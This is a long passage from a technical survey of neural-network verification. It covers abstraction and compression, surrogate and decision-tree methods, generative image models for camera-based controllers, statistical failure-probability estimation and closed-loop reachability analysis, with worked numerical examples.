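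A later method, *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), also "freezes" neurons by replacing them with constants. The constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value if higher values raise the network's output, and a lower bound if they reduce it. Freezing a neuron therefore never lowers the output, so proofs about the simpler network again hold for the original.

### Compressed and quantised networks

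Developers also shrink networks to save memory or computing time, but a proof about the small network does not automatically apply to the large one. *DeepAbstract* (2020) describes merging neurons that have nearly the same values on a dataset by keeping one as the representative and adding the others' outgoing weights to its own.

Merging neurons because they behave similarly on a dataset can hide violations. In the example above, both neurons are off whenever x₂ is at least three times x₁, so they look identical if every input in the dataset meets that condition. Merging them into the first neuron gives the output 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), which never exceeds 2. A verifier could then prove that the merged network's output never exceeds 3, even though the original network's output does at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Similar behaviour on a dataset is a good reason to try merging two neurons, but a proof about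 the merged network needs a proven bound on the merging error before it applies to the original.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives such a bound for a related kind of compression. Its method merges neurons that have similar bounds and uses interval propagation to enclose everything they could contribute to the next layer. The smaller network therefore accounts for every value the merged neurons could take, so a "safe" verdict on it provably holds for the original network.

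Quantisation, which rounds the weights to a small set of values, keeps every neuron but still changes the function. Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple of 1/128 changes it by at most 1/256. For a neuron with 50 inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum can change by up to 50/256, or about 0.2. Later layers can multiply this error, just as they multiply the sensitivity bounds in the previous section. A proof about the quantised network covers the original only if the accumulated error is smaller than the safety margin, and the same condition applies when using a proof about the original to cover the quantised network. If the quantised network is the one that will be deployed, it is simpler to verify that network directly.

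### Linear models with an error band

Some tools for analysing moving systems accept linear functions but not neural networks. To use them, a developer can divide the input region into cells, fit a linear function to the network in each cell, and add a band around it wide enough to contain the network's output there. This approach fits the network as a whole, whereas a linear relaxation bounds each neuron.

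A surrogate works well for the two-input network from the earlier sections. The network's output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. When both inputs are between −1 and 1, that larger value is between 0 and 1, so the surrogate x₁ + 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The surrogate is at most 1.5, so the network's output is at most 2, which is the exact maximum.

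Proving the error band can be as hard as the question the surrogate was meant to simplify, because the band is a property of the original network. The triangle relaxation proves only that the output is at most x₁ + 2, which limits the error above the surrogate to 1.5 instead of 0.5. The resulting bound is 3, no better than the relaxation gave without a surrogate.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, met this problem with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary a generated camera image. They wanted to analyse a controller that adjusts the steering continuously, and split the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, their method:

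1. simulates a short movement from random starting points, and draws an enlarged box around the start and end points;
2. fits a linear function to the network's outputs in that box;
3. takes the largest differences between the function and the network as the error band;
4. computes where the aircraft can go if its steering stays within the band, and enlarges the box if the aircraft can leave it.

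With these models, the analysis found that the aircraft would stay on the runway when starting from 84% of the state space. An older approach, which assumes a fixed number of steering updates per second, found the same for 90% of the state space at one update per second, 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred. The share fell because the older approach's approximation errors build up at every step.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then tried to prove the error bands with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, another verifier. The tools were inconclusive for about 80% of the cells, and most α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit. Most of the bands they settled were correct, but a few were false, with counterexamples about 5% beyond the band. After the researchers widened all the bands by 10%, the safe share was still 83%.

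The 83% depends on bands that are mostly unproved, because widening a band does not prove that it contains the network's steering command. If the command falls outside its band somewhere, the aircraft could leave the runway from a state the analysis marked as safe. The unanswered queries became the LinearizeNN benchmark in the verification competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its network has 203,000 parameters, and the benchmark's proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side because the competition's format could not compare outputs with inputs directly.

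### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point. Each path through the tree is a short list of linear inequalities, which existing solvers handle well. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network's policy.

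A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover from the tree's mistakes. VIPER therefore runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, and labels each state with the action the network would take. It adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new tree, and repeats. It weights each state by the difference between the expected reward of the network's choice and that of the worst action, so states where a wrong action could lose more reward count more. For the video game Pong, this produced a 769-node tree with a perfect score, while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

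Bastani and colleagues then measured how far they could change the inputs before the Pong tree chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds at each of five states. For a neural network that played the same game, *Reluplex* took 12 to 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

The most informative test used a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall. The network and a tree of 31 nodes both played perfectly in 50 test games. But the solver Z3 found a counterexample for the tree, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Either adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed this, and Z3 then proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

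The original network did not have that fault, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. Neither the counterexample nor the later proof carries over to the network, because the tree was trained to match it only on visited states. Checking the tree misses any violation that comes from a network mistake the tree does not copy.

To transfer the proof to the network, one would have to show that the network chooses the tree's action throughout the region of every leaf. This would almost always fail, because the two are unlikely to switch actions at exactly the same point. VIPER avoids the problem by using the tree as the controller instead of the network. The proof then covers the controller that runs, but the tree has to perform well enough. For a simulated running robot, even a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189.

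### Generated images in place of a camera

For a network that takes camera images, the surroundings may be harder to describe than the network. The safety property should cover every image the camera could take from a given position, but no formula defines that set. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replace the camera with a second network that generates images. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

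Their test case is the taxiing aircraft, a Cessna with a camera on its wing. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables that account for other variation in the image. Joining the generator to the controller reduces the problem from 128 pixel inputs to four inputs.

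This generator was too complex for most verification tools, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. They then computed the possible steering commands for each of 16,384 cells and used the results to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting point across its width, if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre within 16 seconds.

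The proof covers only images that the small generator can produce, so it doesn't extend to the larger generator or a real camera. For example, skid marks might mislead the controller, but the proof would miss this if the small generator never draws them. The researchers also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near the ends of the original range had visible flaws. As a result, the proof covers fewer images.

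To measure what the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The 
generator's recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance. The measure revealed that a second small generator, trained differently, mostly produced views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway. But recall is measured only on the training images, so it gives no information about other weather, times of day or runways.

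Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, extended the approach to a car that must brake before hitting an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later determined whether each cell was safe for the same greyscale generator. They also built a colour image generator, which they call a world model. A cell counts as unsafe if at least one simulated run from it ends in a collision.

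| Generator | Study | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete answer for the greyscale GAN therefore applies to a model that imitates the camera poorly. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the GAN's images scored 0.449 against images held out of training. The colour world model scored 0.823 with only 29,000 parameters. Cai and colleagues also limited each of the GAN's four latent variables to within 0.01 of zero, which presumably leaves little variation between images at the same distance.

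The world model's latent variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a developer can state which conditions a proof covers. The analysis lets these conditions change independently at every step, 20 times a second. It therefore includes runs with flickering light that would never occur on a road, and these can cause false alarms.

For the colour system, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance. The released version uses an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, which was too slow to verify in full, so they used a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters. Its average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. The colour results therefore do not apply to the released controller, even if the images are perfect.

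None of these generators has a proven bound on how far its images can differ from a real camera's. A developer could widen the check to include every image within some distance of a generated one, and the proof would then cover any real image within that distance. But the developer would need real images to measure how often the camera's images are that close to a generated one.

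## Estimating how often the network fails

When a developer can't prove that a network never violates a safety property, it may be enough to show that violations are rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that some risk is acceptable in most applications. When the property is false, the violation rate is also more informative than a single counterexample, which doesn't show whether violations fill half the input region or a billionth of it.

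### Failure probability

The failure probability is the chance of a violation when inputs come from a stated distribution. Corso and colleagues define it the same way for whole runs, with the disturbance model as the distribution. Adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely failure, whereas the failure probability is the total probability of all failures.

The failure probability depends on the distribution of inputs as much as on the network. For example, suppose the output of the two-input network from the earlier sections, x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, must not exceed 1.9. If all pairs of inputs between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the network fails about 2.6% of the time. But it can fail only when x₁ is above 0.9. If x₁ exceeds 0.9 only once in 10,000 uses, the failure probability is at most 0.01%.

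Even a failure probability of zero doesn't rule out counterexamples. If the only forbidden output is exactly 2, the violations are the inputs with x₁ = 1, which form one edge of the square. An edge has no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it, but someone could still choose x₁ = 1 deliberately.

### How much a clean test allows

The simplest test runs the network on n independent random inputs and counts the failures. Suppose there are none. If the failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

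(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

The 95% describes the test, not the network. A network that fails more often than the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. If a team tests twenty networks, or twenty revisions of one network, whose failure rates are all just above the limit, it can therefore expect about one to pass by luck.

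Random sampling usually misses rare violations. If a violation fills one millionth of the input region, 10,000 random samples have a 99% chance of missing it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with networks they had trained to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing. The robot typically fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the network's entire training used.

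When failures occur, the estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Its typical relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs if the true failure rate is p. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, with 10ʳ⁺² samples needed for a failure rate of 10⁻ʳ.

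### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are common. It then corrects for the change with weights. If d(x) is the probability density of input x under the stated distribution and q(x) is its density under the new one, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × the sum of d(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

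Suppose an aircraft's controller fails when a gust exceeds 5 standard deviations, and gusts follow a standard normal distribution. The failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 350 million runs for a 10% error. If the tester instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 5, half the runs fail. A failure at gust x gets the weight exp(12.5 − 5x), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and smaller for stronger gusts. The average weight over all runs, counting safe runs as zero, converges to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and about 570 runs are enough for a 10% error.

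Suppose that gusts below −5 also make the controller fail, which doubles the true rate to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A sample centred on 5 produces a gust below −5 about once in 10²³ draws, so the tester never sees these failures and reports 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, half the true rate. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the error, because it gives almost the same number each time. The estimate is still right on average in theory, because a single gust below −5 would carry a weight of more than 10¹⁶, but no one could run enough tests to see one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage.

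Drawing half the gusts around 5 and half around −5 gives the right rate with the same 570 runs. But the tester has to know about both kinds of failure beforehand or find them while sampling. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of distributions that is adjusted as samples come in, and reports accurate estimates for failure rates from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵.

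For whole runs, the tester needs a distribution over sequences of disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents SPAIS, a method that trains small neural networks to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state. The weight of a run is the product of d/q over its time steps. The paper compares SPAIS with three other methods on four simulated systems, using 50,000 runs per estimate. The table shows the average size of the error relative to the true rate.

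| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits its sampling distribution to the most useful samples so far. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the method sampled falls in only one direction and reported about half the true rate, as in the gust example. The "true" rates are themselves estimated from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, these runs contain about 200 failures, so the estimate is uncertain by about 7%. SPAIS's 6% error is too small to distinguish from error in that estimate.

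Choosing the sampling distribution q gets harder as the number of inputs grows. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) studies a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and adds random noise to all 784 pixels. A standard method places part of q around each "dominating point", roughly the most likely failure in its part of the failure region, but even this tiny network has a huge number of such points.

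Recent methods therefore use a model to choose where to sample. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to produce disturbances that lead to failure. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate to guide sampling when each run of the real simulation takes a lot of computation. Errors in the surrogate waste runs but don't bias the estimate, as long as the real simulation is used to determine which runs fail and the sampling distribution still covers every kind of failure.

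### Learned failure predictors

Uesato and colleagues had earlier used a learned model for the same purpose. Their failure predictor is a neural network that estimates f(x), the chance that a run starting from condition x ends in failure. Runs from the same condition can end differently because the rest of the run is random.

The most efficient sampling distribution is proportional to the original one times the square root of f. Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail one time in 100, while the rest fail one time in a million. The square roots of these failure rates are 0.1 and 0.001, so about half the runs should begin from hard starts instead of 1% of them. The algorithm draws a start x from the original distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and simulates only the starts it keeps. It counts each failure as 1/√f(x), averages over the simulated runs, and multiplies the result by the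 average of √f over a large number of starts drawn from the original distribution. Computing the average of √f requires only the predictor, not simulation.

The predictor is hard to train because the finished humanoid controller falls too rarely to provide examples. Uesato and colleagues trained it on runs from earlier in the controller's training, when it fell often, assuming that weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final version fails, as long as it correctly ranks starting conditions by how likely they are to lead to failure.

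They tested the method on five humanoid controllers and five networks that drove a simulated car. The search rows give medians over the five.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash of the car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one fall of the humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

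Finding a fall took 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Estimating the failure rate took hundreds of times as many runs as finding one fall, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not just the first one found.

If the predictor gives some dangerous starts a very low score, the algorithm rarely simulates them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the algorithm and using the plain sampling estimate if it is based on several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for plain sampling to find. A simpler method, restarting from the conditions that had caused falls in training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers. That controller had presumably learned to handle those starts without becoming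 safe in general.

The predictor also helped choose between controllers. Plain sampling found no failure in 36 of the 50 versions saved during training, even after 500,000 runs, so it could not rank them. With the predictor, the same number of runs led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no separate sampling distribution. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones, using the margin that falls below zero when the property fails. Webb and colleagues apply it to neural networks as follows:

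1. Draw N inputs from the stated distribution and compute the margin of each.
2. Find the threshold that separates the tenth of inputs with the lowest margins from the rest. If it is already below zero, use zero instead.
3. Discard the inputs above the threshold, and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back above the threshold. The steps follow a standard rule (Metropolis–Hastings) that keeps the inputs distributed as they should be.
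5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

In the gust example with a single limit at 5, the first threshold is about 1.28, which a tenth of all gusts exceed. The next five are about 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. After six rounds, the remaining gusts represent one millionth of the original distribution, and 29% of them exceed 5. The estimate is therefore 0.29 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct, and no round involved an event rarer than one in ten.

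If the property is true, the threshold never reaches zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero, which does not prove that the property is true. A positive estimate is more definite because the algorithm has found an actual counterexample.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found 172 to be false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 and estimated a violation rate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed 8 of the false ones. Violations of these 8 must be extremely rare, since finding none in 10 billion samples puts the upper limit on their rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with about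 3 minutes for plain sampling.

Splitting used N = 10,000 inputs, and each input took 1,000 random steps per round, so each round required 10 million runs of the network. Estimating a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about ten rounds, or 100 million runs, which is a hundredth of what plain sampling used. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

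A failure rate can also reveal gradual shifts in robustness. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its resistance to changes of 0.2 improved too, but its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds.

Splitting relies on the margin to guide the search towards violations. Suppose the margin falls steadily towards one corner of the region without reaching zero there, while the only violation is in a narrow dip elsewhere. The early rounds keep the inputs near the corner and discard those around the dip, and small random steps are unlikely to return to it. The algorithm can then report a failure probability of zero even though the property is false.

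In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the margin with a learned score. An encoder network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close this list is to the lists for known failures. They compared this method with an older version of splitting, using random changes to 100 images of handwritten digits. The true average failure rate was 0.40%. The five best learned scores gave averages within about 0.3% of that value, while the older version gave 0.96%, more than twice the true rate.

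The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Wang and colleagues trace the older version's error to a badly chosen threshold, which counted some harmless inputs as failures. Webb and colleagues avoid this mistake by stopping exactly where the network's label changes. Plain sampling can also easily estimate a failure rate of 0.40%, so the test gives little evidence about much rarer failures. The learned score also needs examples of failures to start from.

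Wang and colleagues also prove that, under a condition on the estimate in each round, there is at most a 5% chance that the result is ever 20 or more times too high. This guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are more dangerous in a safety check. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops error limits for importance sampling that hold for a finite number of runs, whereas many standard error formulas are exact only as the number of runs approaches infinity.

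### Randomised smoothing

Some statistical methods, such as randomised smoothing for classifiers, certify a statement about a whole set of inputs or outputs at a stated confidence. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) traces randomised smoothing to work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019.

The method builds a new classifier from the network. For each image, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the network gives this label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The new classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

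R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. Changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the boundary between the label and all others is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the cloud must move exactly R before half of it has crossed.

The tester can't know p exactly, but the zero-failure bound gives a lower limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.75. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.69. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, this covers changing every number by about 3/255. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius grows only to 1.00. If the network gives the label on 90% of noisy copies, no number of samples can certify a radius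 above 0.32.

The certificate holds for any change within the radius R, even the worst one an adversary could choose, but not for larger changes. The only randomness comes from the noise, which the tester controls. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a developer who deploys the network without the noise loses the guarantee. The certificate also requires the noisy copies to be independent.

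Hashemi and colleagues point out that certifying a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, requires all the pixels' certificates to hold at once. The chances of error add up, so a thousand certificates with 99.9% confidence each guarantee nothing jointly. Each pixel therefore needs a much stricter certificate.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach comes from optimisation. The tester draws N random inputs, called scenarios, and finds the best solution that satisfies the requirements for all of them, such as the smallest box that contains all N outputs. The method then limits the probability that a new input breaks the solution. For a convex optimisation problem with k adjustable numbers, this probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

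the sum of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to k − 1 is at most β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. With k = 1, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the zero-failure bound again.

A range for one output has two adjustable numbers, its lower and upper ends. For 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence, ε and β are both 0.001 and N is 9,230. The lowest and highest of 9,230 sampled outputs then enclose at least 99.9% of all outputs, at that confidence. A box for the five outputs of an ACAS Xu network has ten adjustable numbers and needs about 23,000 samples. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

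The formula doesn't apply to the output ranges that SobolBox finds, because Sobol points are not independent random draws. Even with independent draws, up to one input in a thousand could produce an output outside the range.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the related theory of tolerance limits inside a bounding method. The method estimates the range of each hidden neuron from samples. These ranges are narrower than those from propagated bounds, so the linear relaxations are tighter. Because the ranges come from samples, the final bounds hold only for a stated fraction of the inputs, at a stated confidence.

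### Conformal output sets

NNV's statistical mode relies on conformal inference, a method for turning a sample of past errors into a limit on future ones. The tester computes an error score for each of m random inputs and sorts the scores. The ℓ-th smallest score becomes the limit. A new score stays within this limit with probability at least 1 − ε, at a confidence of

1 − B(1 − ε; ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

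where B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with the last two numbers as its parameters. Hashemi and colleagues use the second-largest score, so ℓ = m − 1. With m = 8,000, this gives 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence. Tumlin and colleagues use m = 9,230 to raise the confidence to 99.9%. The number is the same as for the two-number scenario problem because the two formulas are then identical.

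The scores measure the error of a surrogate. Random inputs can't prove a limit on this error for the whole region, but they can support one for 99.9% of inputs. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on random inputs and use the results to build a surrogate whose reachable set is easy to compute.
2. Measure the surrogate's error on m new random inputs.
3. Use the conformal limit to enlarge the surrogate's reachable set.
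4. Check whether the enlarged set contains a forbidden output.

An earlier version trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate, but computing its reachable set took too much time and memory when many pixels could change. Hashemi and colleagues instead take the convex hull of a few thousand sampled outputs, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Their surrogate runs the original network and moves its output to the nearest point of the hull. The surrogate can't produce anything outside the hull, so its reachable set is known without analyzing the network. To save memory, they first compress the outputs to fewer dimensions, and the measured error includes the loss from this compression.

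The analysis time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. An analysis took 5.6 minutes on average for a segmentation network with 14.8 million parameters that marks the lungs in X-ray images, and 18.3 minutes for one with 12.5 million parameters that segments street scenes. Tumlin and colleagues checked three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, and got "safe" for all three in about two minutes each. They note that the enlarged set is not an over-approximation and may leave out some outputs, so "safe" is a weaker guarantee here than in NNV's other modes.

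For a single property stated in advance, plain testing can support an equally strong claim with fewer samples. The table compares the sample sizes needed for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence.

| Result | Samples |
|---|---|
| No violation of one property among random inputs | 6,905 |
| Range of one output (scenario approach) | 9,230 |
| Box around five outputs (scenario approach) | about 23,000 |
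| Set of all outputs together (conformal inference in NNV) | 9,230, plus those for building the surrogate |

The conformal set is more useful when there are many properties to check. It covers every pixel's scores at once, so the chances of error don't add up as they do with separate certificates. A developer can also use it later to check properties nobody had thought of during sampling, or as input to another step of an analysis.

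### Changed distributions, dependent samples and adversaries

Except for randomised smoothing, these guarantees apply only to inputs drawn from the distribution used in the test. If conditions change so that the probability of any event can shift by up to one percentage point, a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate becomes 1.1%. A limit of one in a million becomes slightly more than 1%, so almost all the benefit of 3 million clean runs is lost. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust form of conformal inference that allows for such a change, but the tester still has to decide in advance how large a change to allow for.

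The formulas for clean runs, scenarios and conformal sets also assume independent samples. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 9,230 images in about five minutes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and all show the same road in the same weather, so they carry far less information than 9,230 images from separate drives. Treating them as independent would make the stated confidence much too high.

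An adversary searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. A violation that fills one billionth of the region hardly affects the failure rate, but an attacker who can follow the gradient may find it in a few steps. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and suggest that when someone is actively looking for failures, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

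## Networks that control a moving system

A network that steers a car or an aircraft runs repeatedly, and each command changes its next inputs. The network and the system it controls therefore form a closed loop. A safety property, such as two aircraft never colliding, covers the system's behavior over time, so a proof about single outputs of the network is not enough to establish it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, illustrate this with a property that Katz and colleagues had checked on the ACAS Xu networks, which is that the network advises a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Even if this always holds, the turn may come too late, or the network may change its advice a few seconds later. A violation would not prove that a collision follows, either. A verifier also needs equations for how the aircraft respond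 to each command.

### Following the loop

Closed-loop reachability works through a run one command at a time. Xiang and colleagues, who developed the simulation-guided splitting described earlier, use this procedure:

1. Take a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for states in this set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the system can reach before the next command, for any starting state and any command within the bounds. Existing tools for differential equations can do this.
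4. Go back to step 2 with the new set, and repeat until the end of the period under study.

If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for that period. This follows from the construction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which guarantees that if the set at one step contains every state the system can be in, the set at the next step does too. If a set contains a forbidden state, the verdict is "unknown".

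Xiang and colleagues applied the procedure to a car following another that suddenly brakes. A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.2 seconds. They proved that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 25 rounds of the loop. The proof covers a narrow range of situations, with the starting positions known to within a metre or two and the speeds to within 0.2 metres per second.

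### How the error grows

An error in one round enlarges the starting set of the next, so errors can build up quickly. Suppose a state x must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the network outputs −x/2, and the system adds this command to x. Every step therefore halves x, and the system is clearly safe. (A network with two ReLUs can compute this command exactly, as −½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(−x).)

If x lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation puts the command between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exact. But adding the two intervals puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require a command of +0.5 at x = 1, where the actual command is −0.5. Because interval addition ignores how the command depends on x, the computed set grows by half at every step while the true set shrinks by half. After ten steps, the computed set reaches ±57.7 and the true set ±0.001.

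The bounds on the network are already exact here, so tightening them would not help. For this reason, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) warns that directly combining a good network verifier with a good reachability tool can produce sets that are much too large.

When the motion is nonlinear, the growth can also speed up, because approximations of nonlinear functions usually get worse as the set gets wider. Xie and Alanwar measured this on an oscillator that switches smoothly between weak and strong damping, using a formula rather than a trained network. They compared two versions of one method. The first replaces nonlinear functions with Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near a single point. The second uses Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the accuracy over the whole set.

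The Taylor version's set was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev version's at step 17, 7.8 times as large at step 20 and 30 times as large at step 21. The Taylor calculation broke down at step 22. The Chebyshev version's sets stayed close to the simulated runs for all 100 steps and proved the system safe. Xie and Alanwar had deliberately chosen a starting set that only the Chebyshev version could handle. For this family of oscillators, the widest starting set the Chebyshev version could handle was only 9% to 16% wider than the Taylor version's. A small gain in precision can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds.

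### Keeping the sets small

One remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. In the example, intervals can prove that x stays between −1 and 1 for ten steps if the verifier starts from 58 equal pieces. Each piece still grows by half at every step, but it starts small enough to remain within the limits. With four such variables, the same precision would take 58⁴ pieces, or about 11 million. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) identifies efficient splitting for closed loops as an open problem.

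Another remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. Linear bounds on the two ReLUs, with a lower slope of ½, show that the command is within 0.25 of −x/2. The next state is therefore within 0.25 of x/2, and so within ±0.75. The computed set now shrinks at every step, though more slowly than the true set.

| Method | Limit on x after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
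| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±7.6 | ±57.7 |
| Linear bounds | ±0.75 | ±0.24 | ±0.056 |
| Exact answer | ±0.5 | ±0.031 | ±0.001 |

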